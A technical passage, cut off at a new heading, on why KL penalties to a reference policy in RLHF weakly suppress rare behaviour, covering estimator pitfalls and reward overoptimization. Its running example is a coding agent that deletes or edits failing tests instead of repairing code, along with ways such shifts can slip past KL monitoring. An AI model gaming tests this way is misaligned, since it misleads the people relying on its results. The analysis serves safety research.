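# When KL penalties to a reference policy fail under support mismatch

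## The KL penalty and what it charges for rare behaviour

Reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system's policy step by step so that its behaviour earns a higher score, called the reward. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Training with such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can supply the reward instead.

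A reward model is a stand-in for what its designers want, and training that pushes hard on the stand-in turns up responses that score well and are bad. Developers therefore hold the policy near a reference policy, a frozen model whose behaviour they already trust, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

> expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

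KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, draw responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, take the natural logarithm of the ratio, and average. Writing π for the policy, π_ref for the reference and y for a response,

> KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The result comes in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty weight β sets the price: at β = 0.05, twenty nats of divergence cost one point of reward.

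### What the penalty is for, and where developers still use it

The penalty would still be needed even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy maximises expected reward alone by putting all its probability on the single best-scoring response. Without a penalty, training therefore drives a language model towards producing the same text every time. When the reward is imperfect, the penalty also has to keep the policy away from responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as carrying fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, add that the penalty should mitigate catastrophic forgetting,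 the loss of earlier skills.

In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular regulariser, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and used a controller to adjust the penalty's strength, β, raising it when the policy had drifted too far and lowering it when the policy had drifted too little. The open training library open-instruct now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

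Recipes for reasoning models and for agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) have moved away from the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, drops the term "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, train with no KL penalty and no reference policy. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero for small models that work in a terminal. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but had lowered the reward. *GLM-5* and *Tmax* do limit drift between the copy of the policy that generates responses and the copy being trained. This helps keep single updates stable but does not bound how far a long run can move from its starting point.

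Part of the case for dropping the penalty is Lambert's argument that verifiable rewards, which come from a checking program, are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The *Tmax* data give some reason for caution. A language-model judge marked 76.4% of the 14,601 tasks first generated as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 10.9% as leaking the answer. The team repaired the tasks it could. Its 9-billion-parameter model then scored 65.6 on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of terminal work, compared with 59.8 when trained on the unrepaired tasks and 49.4 before any training. Training with β = 0 on the unrepaired tasks therefore still improved the model, but by less than training on the repaired set.

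Other results favour keeping some penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that grades each response against others to the same prompt, collapsed without its KL term when the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end. That term penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the data, so the result supports penalising drift in general more than it supports a fixed reference. Shah and colleagues, who use the initial model as their reference, find that the penalty can stabilise training on responses from an out-of-date copy of the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* technical report (2025) says that the best penalty strength varies by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. Another option is to keep the penalty but replace the reference from time to time. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025)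 say that a method named ProRL does this and recovers the performance lost with a fixed reference.

### Zero and almost zero

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. KL(policy ‖ reference) can be finite only if the policy's support lies inside the reference's. If the policy gives 1% to a response that has probability zero under the reference, the sum contains the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which makes the divergence infinite however closely the two agree on other responses. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), on agents that learn from rewritten versions of their own attempts, states the support condition before using the formula, although it then trains with no KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes from the start that the base model gives every possible text some probability, so the condition always holds.

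For a language model, that assumption holds automatically. The network's last layer scores each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. An exponential is never zero, so every token has positive probability, and so does every response, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If response length is limited, the KL is therefore always finite, though it may be huge. Training software adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the products would round to zero.

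The support of a softmax model contains every string of tokens, including harmful ones, so keeping a policy within that support rules out nothing. Shah and colleagues write that the penalty is designed to constrain the policy to the support of the reference, and Lambert notes that the best policy under the penalty stays inside that support. Both statements are correct, but they don't imply that the penalty excludes any response. The practical problem is support mismatch in a looser sense, where the trained policy puts noticeable probability on responses to which the reference gives none or almost none.

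Exact zeros can still enter language-model training through the sampling settings. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this truncation destabilises training because the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained then have different sets of possible tokens. The fix was to record which tokens the sampler cut off and apply the same cut to the trained policy. If a developer truncated the reference this way but not the trained policy, a single excluded token would make the KL infinite.

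### The price of one per cent

Suppose the reference gives some response probability q. Training raises that probability to 1% and scales every other response down by the same factor. The divergence then has two terms:

> KL = 0.01 · log(0.01 / q) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / (1 − q))

At q = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, for a total of 0.082 nats. At q = 10⁻¹², the total is 0.220 nats.

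| Reference probability q | Probability ratio | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ policy), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 thousand | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 million | 0.151 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 0.220 | 0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.010 |

Making a response a million times rarer under the reference policy adds only 0.14 nats to the KL penalty. This is because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the reference probability q, weighted by the policy's own probability for the response, which here is 0.01. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 0.023 nats, so the penalty passes one nat only when q is near 10⁻⁴⁶. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero, with no jump at zero, but it grows so slowly that a designer who expects "almost never" to be penalised nearly as heavily as "never" will be badly wrong.

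At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 0.082 nats gives a penalty of 0.004 in units of reward. If the rare response scores one point more than the others, producing it 1% of the time raises expected reward by 0.01, more than twice the penalty. If the reference policy's probability q for that response is 10⁻¹², the penalty is 0.011, which slightly exceeds the gain.

Scaling the other responses down evenly reaches 1% with the smallest KL penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the decomposition that shows this. If all responses are sorted into classes, the KL between two policies equals the KL between their class probabilities plus an average of the KLs inside each class. That average is never negative, and it is zero when the policy keeps the reference's proportions inside each class. *Terminal-RSI* applies the same kind of two-outcome bound to whole families of solutions.

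The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds on the penalty, and q can be the probability of a whole kind of behaviour, such as every response in which a coding agent edits the tests it has to pass. Defining q this way is more useful because any single long response is already rare. If the reference gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.37, even an ordinary response has a total probability of about 10⁻²¹⁶.

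### The two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric. The RLHF penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), is called reverse KL and averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference's responses. The reference almost never produces the rare response, so that response adds almost nothing to forward KL. The rest comes from the policy's slightly lower probability on all other responses. In the example, this is about 0.010 nats, whether q is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² or zero.

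Forward KL therefore stays finite when the policy does something new, but it barely changes with how new the behaviour is. It becomes infinite when the policy gives probability zero to something that the reference does. If the reference gives a response 1% probability and the policy drops it entirely, reverse KL is 0.010 nats and forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL suits a developer who worries about new and unwanted behaviour better, because it at least penalises behaviour more when it is rarer under the reference.

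Lambert describes forward KL as mass-covering, because the model has to spread out over everything its target does, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on one part of the target and leave out the rest. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example texts, minimises forward KL from the data to the model. Forward KL is rare in RLHF because, according to Liu and colleagues, it is averaged over responses from the reference, while the responses available during training come from the policy.

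Reverse KL can also be used without a separate reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final training stage that merges more than ten specialist models into one. The student model generates text, and training minimises a weighted sum of the KLs from the student to each specialist. Each KL penalises text that is rare under its specialist, just as a KL penalty to a reference policy penalises text that is rare under the reference.

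### The policy that training aims at

The objective has an exact solution, and it shows how reward and rarity trade off when training goes as far as it can. Define

> π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of response y and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

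> r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z

Now put this into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what is left is

> expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy if Z is finite. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this argument. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero.

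For two responses a and b, the odds of a over b under the best policy are their odds under the reference times exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). That multiplier depends only on the reward gap and β, not on how rare either response was under the reference. With a gap of one point and β = 0.05, it is e²⁰, about 485 million.

Suppose the earlier response with q = 10⁻⁶ scores 1 and all others score 0. Its odds under the reference are one to a million. Multiplying them by 485 million gives 485 to one, so the best policy gives this response about 99.8% of its probability. The divergence is then 13.8 nats and the penalty is 0.69, which is too small to prevent the shift because the policy still has a net gain of 0.31 over staying at the reference.

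The outcome depends sharply on β. At β = 0.1 the same response gets 2.2% of the probability. Roughly, a response that beats the rest by a fixed reward gap gets most of the probability when log(1/q) is less than the gap divided by β. For a gap of one and β = 0.05, that means any q above 2 × 10⁻⁹. A response with q = 10⁻¹² gets only 0.05% at that β, but 99.7% if β is lowered to 0.03. A KL penalty can therefore suppress very rare behaviour if β is large enough relative to the reward gap. But a developer seldom knows the reference probability of a behaviour nobody has thought of, or how highly an imperfect reward model would score it.

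Replacing the reference also shifts the line. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if every round of training reaches its optimum, i rounds with a fresh reference each time lead to the same policy as one round with β divided by i. In the example, one reset at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the 10⁻¹² response by e²⁰ a second time, raising its probability from 0.05% to more than 99.99%. In the paper's experiments, resets did better than a fixed β, and better than a schedule that lowered β in step while keeping the old reference. The paper attributes this to the penalty holding the policy near the good region that the previous round had found. That explanation relies on trusting the previous round's policy, and any rare, bad behaviour that round let in becomes part of the next reference.

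Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior belief, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the updated belief. This reading makes both failures easy to see. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so if the reference gives a response zero probability, the penalty is infinite and no reward can offset it, even if the designers wanted that response. (Zero or near-zero reference probabilities can also cause exploding gradients in software.) But evidence of 485 million to one outweighs a prior of one in a million, because the penalty is logarithmic and so stays small enough for a reward to offset even when the reference probability is only slightly above zero.

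Real training may stop well short of π*. A policy has to produce a response before a reward can reinforce it, and Ivison and colleagues sample 32 responses to each of 8 prompts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 responses in total. A behaviour whose probability stayed at 10⁻⁶ would have about a one-in-eight chance of appearing at all. Limited sampling provides this protection, and the KL penalty adds little to it. The protection weakens as soon as training rewards a milder form of the behaviour and makes the rare form more likely too.

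### Why the budget belongs to the whole response

Developers often treat KL as a budget with a fixed limit in nats. For a language model, they can measure it per token or per response, and the two measures give very different impressions. As Shah and colleagues explain, the KL between whole responses is the sum of the token-level divergences along the response, averaged over responses from the trained policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code commonly applies the penalty token by token, while the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the response. The reward model scores the response as a whole, and the formula for π* is also about whole responses.

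A KL allowance of just 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens and 655 nats over 65,536 tokens, the longest response in the main *Tmax* runs. Making a behaviour certain requires a total KL of log(1/q), where q is the behaviour's probability under the reference. That is 13.8 nats if the reference shows the behaviour once in a million responses and 27.6 nats if it does so once in a trillion. Twenty nats are enough for the policy to do every time what the reference does twice in a billion responses.

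A large change at a single token can also leave the per-token average KL small. Suppose one token determines whether an agent repairs a program or deletes the failing test. Raising the probability of the token that leads to deletion from one in a million to nearly 1 adds 13.8 nats at that position. The later tokens can follow the reference policy exactly, given that choice, and so add nothing. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the KL is 0.0014 nats per token.

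Per-token KL figures are common. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages both the KL and reward terms over the tokens of a response. This keeps their relative weight the same, but a KL value from that formula must be multiplied by the response length to be comparable with log(1/q). *DeepSeek-V3.2* also discards some low-reward responses when the average per-token log-ratio between the sampling policy and the current policy exceeds a threshold. A large shift at one token of a long response could easily stay under such a threshold. Averaging over prompts dilutes the KL figure further. A policy that makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on one prompt in a thousand, and changes nothing else, has an average KL of 0.014 nats per response.

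Measuring the KL budget over the whole response puts it on the right scale but does not show which parts of the response used it. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) splits the penalty on a reasoning model into a part from generating text, which has one term per token, and a part from each decision to stop or continue, which has a single term. Wording can dominate the total simply because it has more terms. A total of 14 nats could come from slightly altered phrasing across a thousand tokens, or equally from one decision that the reference would make once in a million responses.

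## Penalties, gradients and estimates that grow without limit

For a language model, the KL penalty on rare behaviour rises so slowly that it often stays small. In robot control, the same penalty can reach thousands of nats and stop a policy from learning. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, traced the problem to the reference policy. They studied simulated robots that learn in two stages. A neural network first learns to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trains a second policy, with the first network as its reference. The penalty should speed up learning, because a robot that stays near competent behaviour spends less time on random movements.

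### How a narrow reference inflates the penalty

A robot's actions are continuous quantities, so a policy cannot list a probability for each one. It usually outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depend on the current state. If the reference has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the KL for one action dimension is

> KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

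A Gaussian gives every action positive density, so this is always finite. It can still be enormous, because the gap between the means enters as (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²). Dividing σ₀ by ten multiplies that term by a hundred. For a gap of 0.1:

| Reference standard deviation σ₀ | Mean-gap term, nats | Pull on the action, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

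The policy's spread has the same effect. If σ is 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.001, the term σ²/(2σ₀²) adds 5,000 nats even when the means agree.

The logarithm keeps the penalty small for language models, but not here, because a Gaussian's density falls with the exponential of the squared distance from the mean, and taking the logarithm still leaves the squared distance. At σ₀ = 0.001, an action 0.1 from the mean is a hundred standard deviations out, and the reference gives it a density about 10²¹⁷¹ times lower than at the peak, which is more certainty than any set of demonstrations could justify.

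The last column of the table matters most for training, which follows the gradient of the objective. In this method the policy produces an action by passing random noise through a function of its parameters, so the software can trace how a small change in the parameters would move the action. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient then contains the term

> β · (a − μ₀) / σ₀²

multiplied by the sensitivity of the action a to the parameters. At a fixed distance from the reference's mean, this term grows without limit as σ₀ goes to zero. The reward gradient has no matching factor, so the penalty ends up dictating the update. The trouble also spreads to the network that predicts future reward, since its target already has the penalties subtracted. In the experiments that network's gradients exploded too.

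### Why the imitation becomes falsely certain

A σ₀ of 0.001 comes from ordinary fitting rather than a deliberate choice. Fitting adjusts the network to maximize the density of the expert's actions. At a demonstrated state, the best σ₀ is about the size of the remaining error, so σ₀ shrinks as the fit improves. Because the same weights set σ₀ at every state, it can also shrink at states the expert never visited. The objective has no term for those states, so it doesn't penalize a small σ₀ around the wrong action.

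Rudner and colleagues plotted the reference policy's predicted variance, σ₀², for a door-opening task. It was small along the demonstrations and collapsed to near zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as fitting continued. The variance should instead be highest where there are no demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then sends the policy into those states, where the penalty forces it to match a reference mean that isn't supported by data.

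To isolate the effect of the variance, the team gave the reference a fixed mean function that reaches 60% of optimal performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state (standard deviations of 0.1, 0.07 and 0.03). On simulated walking and running tasks, lower variance made the KL and the gradients explode. Training became unstable, and returns collapsed or stayed low. Because the mean was the same throughout, only the variance can explain the difference. These variances are far less extreme than the one in the last row of the table. Smaller values caused numerical overflow in the gradients.

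### A better reference, with the same divergence

The remedy was to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing a new state with the stored demonstrations. Its variance is low near demonstrated states and returns to a level fixed beforehand far from all of them, where the demonstrations no longer affect its predictions. With this reference and 25 demonstrations, a simulated five-fingered hand learned within 100,000 interactions to open a door 90% of the time. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many interactions.

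To test whether the Gaussian process did better only because its mean was a better imitation, the team reran the door task with references that all shared that mean and differed only in their variances. The mean alone opens the door about 80% of the time. With falsely certain variances from standard neural-network methods, the policy did far worse than this, succeeding at most 20% of the time before declining further. With the Gaussian process's variance, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

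The gap was narrower on a running task with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. References built from several networks, or from one network with random dropout, were competitive. The Gaussian process still did best, and it did equally well with a single demonstration. It is slower, taking 46.5 seconds per round of training with 15,000 data points, compared with 12 seconds for a neural network.

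A floor on the variance is simpler but not sufficient. The network references in these experiments already had a floor of about 0.01 and still failed. A floor keeps the penalty from growing without limit as the variance shrinks, but the penalty can still pull the policy towards bad actions. Suppose that, in a state far from the data, the right action lies one unit from the reference's mean. The mean-gap term is 50 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 0.5 nats at a variance of 1. Raising the floor to 1 everywhere would leave room for exploration, but it would also loosen the penalty near the demonstrations, where the reference is right. The variance needs to be low near the demonstrations and high far from them, which a constant floor cannot achieve.

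Other repairs also fell short:

- **A Laplace distribution** has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its gradient grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It helped slightly on one walking task, and the policies learned nothing useful on the door task or on one that involves turning a pen.
- **A bonus for entropy**, which rewards the imitation for staying uncertain, left variance higher near the demonstrations than away from them, with stray islands of high variance.
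- **An ensemble of networks** avoided the collapse in some regions but not in others.

The successful method kept KL and changed the reference, so these results don't show that KL is the wrong divergence. It also beat methods built on other divergences, but this is weak evidence about the divergences themselves, because those methods differed in other ways and the team did not try another divergence with the Gaussian process. A cleaner comparison is with BRAC, an offline method run with the same learning algorithm and a neural-network reference. BRAC learned more slowly and ended with lower performance.

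### Estimating KL from sampled responses

A softmax has no standard deviation that can shrink to zero. For one token to cost 5,000 nats, the reference would have to score it about 5,000 below its favourite. In language-model training, unlimited growth comes in by another route. An exact KL would need a sum over every possible response, so the software estimates it from the responses it happens to sample. Write δ for π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the probability ratio. Three estimators are common, and their names go back to a 2020 note by John Schulman:

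> k1 = −log δ
>
> k2 = ½ (log δ)²
>
> k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average is correct, but single values can be negative. The average of k2 is wrong, though the error is small when the two policies are close. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero, cancels much of the noise when the policies are close, and keeps every value of k3 at or above zero.

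Training code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating the estimate usually gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores how changing the policy changes which responses it produces. With either method, the update for a sampled response is a weight times the gradient of its log-probability. The response becomes less likely if the weight is positive and more likely if it is negative.

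| For one sampled response | Policy 1%, reference 10⁻⁶ | Policy 10⁻⁶, reference 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of k1 | 9.2 | −9.2 |
| Value of k2 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Value of k3 | 8.2 | 9,990 |
| Correct weight (k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss) | 9.2 | −9.2 |
| Weight from k1 as a loss | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from k3 as a loss | 1.0 | −9,999 |
| Weight from k3 in the reward | 8.2 | 9,990 |

k3 explodes in the right-hand column, where the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference still gives. This is the reverse of a policy taking up behaviour the reference almost never shows. The policy will rarely sample such a response, so the huge weights have a modest average, but they cause occasional very large updates. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the k3-as-loss weight equals the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy. The response in the right-hand column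 contributes about 100 to that variance, and would contribute 100 million if the policy's probability fell to 10⁻¹². The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report links these weights to noisy updates that build up and degrade the model's text.

Even the value of k3 can be badly wrong under mismatch. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a narrow Gaussian to estimate its KL to a wide one. The true value was 1.134. Across four runs, the k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, while the k3 estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 because k3 has infinite variance in this example.

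### How k3 weakens the penalty on new behaviour

The left-hand column shows a less obvious failure. When k3 is used as a loss, as in GRPO, the weight is 1 − δ, which can never exceed 1. The penalty therefore discourages a response that the reference produces once in ten thousand almost as strongly as one it produces once in a trillion.

Tang and Munos explain why. On average, differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), which barely registers how new a behaviour is. They also give the policy this leads to when a whole response counts as one action:

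> π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take β = 0.05 and one response that scores 1 while all others score 0. Whatever its probability under the reference, λ settles just above 1, the other responses together keep about 5%, and the high-scoring response gets 95%. That holds at a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and equally at 10⁻¹². The intended penalty would have held the 10⁻¹² response to 0.05%. So a developer who believes that β = 0.05 suppresses one-in-a-trillion behaviour could be relying on a penalty that the code never applies. GRPO works token by token, so its exact optimum differs, but the calculation carries over to a choice made at a single token.

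Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse. In the right-hand column, its weight is large and has the wrong sign, so it further lowers the probability of a response the policy already underweights. This increases δ and makes the next update stronger. Averaged over samples, and treating the response as one action, the update lowers KL(policy ‖ reference) but raises KL(reference ‖ policy), which has no upper limit.

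Experiments by Shah and colleagues fit this analysis. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. Using k1 as a loss, whose gradient averages to zero and so only adds noise, made several runs unstable. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, it raised the Qwen model's average scores relative to k3 as a loss by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

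Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses at equal β, on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With k3, the policy drifted further from the reference and its rewards varied more, as expected when the penalty's gradient weight cannot exceed 1. The larger model sometimes scored higher with k3 in the early and middle parts of training. A weaker penalty can have this effect, but developers who want one could weaken it more explicitly by lowering β.

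### Corrected estimators

The fix in *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older copy that generated the response:

> (π / π_old) · (δ − 1 − log δ)

When the two copies agree, the ratio is 1 and the value does not change, but the gradient does. Differentiating the ratio adds k3 itself to the weight, which becomes (δ − 1 − log δ) + (1 − δ) = −log δ. In the table, the weight changes from −9,999 to −9.2 when δ is 10,000, and from 1.0 to 9.2 when δ is 0.0001. The DeepSeek team presents the change as a fix for unstable training. It also restores the logarithmic penalty on new behaviour that plain k3 had lost.

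*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gets a similar effect by reporting the value of k3 while backpropagating the gradient of k2. That gradient is exact only if the responses come from the current policy.

Tang and Munos point out that correcting each token's gradient still does not give the gradient for the whole response. A token can lead to text that is very unlikely under the reference, but a token-level loss penalizes only the later tokens for this, not the one that led to them. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Subtracting k1 from the reward does this if the algorithm includes later penalties in each earlier token's return.

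The other limit is the ratio π/π_old, which grows more extreme as the data get older. Developers often clip such ratios, which biases the update. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the ratio by fitting the log-ratio directly with least squares. But its penalty is measured against the policy that generated the data, so it limits each step but not the total distance from a trusted model.

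### Behaviour that no sample contains

All three estimators depend on which responses are sampled. In the earlier example, the policy gives a response 1% probability and the reference gives it 10⁻⁶, for a true KL of 0.082 nats. A batch of 32 responses misses the rare one 72% of the time, and then k1 averages −0.010 and k3 almost exactly zero. If it appears once, k1 jumps to 0.28. Rounding the negative estimates up to zero would only bias the average upwards. An unsampled response earns no reward either, so the error in the estimate matters mainly for monitoring, where a low estimate from a few dozen samples is weak evidence about behaviour at the 1% level.

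Software can estimate the divergence more accurately without sampling more responses, because the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) sums the exact next-token divergence at each position of a sampled response. If one token decides whether a coding agent repairs a program or deletes the failing test, this estimator accounts for a 1% chance of deletion even when every sampled response repairs the program. It still misses a decision that arises only after text that no sample contains.

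Some methods save memory by storing probabilities for only the most probable tokens. Zhang shows that grouping the rest together understates the KL by exactly the divergence within the group. This can hide what a safety monitor is looking for. Suppose the policy and the reference both give the group 1%, but the policy puts all of its 1% on a token to which the reference gives 10⁻⁶. The group then adds zero to the estimate, when it should add 0.092 nats. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) adds a sampled correction for the remaining tokens, which makes the estimate right on average, but the correction again depends on sampling those tokens.

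Averaging over a long response can also hide a single large shift. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards a response if the divergence at any one token exceeds a limit that does not depend on the response's length. If only the sampled tokens' probabilities are available, the paper recommends k2 for this test because k2 reacts to extreme ratios in both directions. It recommends k3 for averages. The test compares the policy that generates responses with the one in training, but a developer could also use it to compare the policy in training with the reference.

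### Exact zeros from truncated sampling

If top-p sampling cuts 5% of the probability, each remaining token becomes 1/0.95 times as likely. Training code that compares these probabilities with untruncated ones computes a ratio of 0.95 at every token, even before the first update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* removes this discrepancy by applying the same truncation to the policy being trained. The DeepSeek team also values truncation because it keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets.

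The removed tokens receive neither reward nor penalty, and the measured KL excludes them. If users later sample from the model without truncation, the training measurements don't cover the policy they are running. If truncation removes 5% of the probability mass at each step, an untruncated response of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one token that training would have excluded.

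Suppose the policy equals the reference except for the 5% cut. The KL is then −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats per token, and k1 estimates it correctly. But k3 averages 0.001, because it needs δ to average 1 to be unbiased, which happens only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. Liu and colleagues give an example with a larger error. If the policy is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reference is uniform between 0 and 2, the KL is 0.69 but k3 averages 0.19.

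Applying the policy's truncation to the reference and renormalizing would remove the offset, but it would also hide the divergence that matters most. If the policy has moved to a set of tokens to which the reference gives a total probability of one in a million, renormalizing the reference over that set removes log(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, from the penalty, and the two policies could then appear identical. Using k1 with the untruncated reference leaves a small offset at each token but preserves those 13.8 nats.

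## Heavy-tailed reward errors

A correctly computed KL penalty can still be far too weak, because it depends only on probabilities. If two responses are equally rare under the reference policy, raising either to the same probability incurs the same penalty, even if the reward model's score is one point too high for one and a million points too high for the other. How well the penalty works therefore depends on how large the reward errors get among rare responses.

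### Proxy and true reward as the policy drifts

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality falls. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They treated the large model's score as the true reward, so they could track both true and proxy rewards throughout.

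They optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Either way, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the true reward:

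> best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
>
> reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b sets how soon the decline begins. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. The policy followed the same curve of true reward against divergence and settled earlier, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide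 to a safe budget for the other.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, although a plain logarithm fits almost as well. Under their theory, which assumes normally distributed true rewards, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data would justify only about 6 more nats.

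A theoretical argument also supports stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a misspecified reward causes catastrophe unless the designers specify that reward in astronomical detail. Training on some misspecified rewards still improves on the starting policy when a KL term limits the optimization.

None of this explains why the true reward falls. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, some of the optimization would go toward increasing the noise, but the true reward would keep rising. So the errors either have a different distribution or depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to reward models becoming unreliable far from their training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when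 the errors can be extremely large.

### Heavy and light tails

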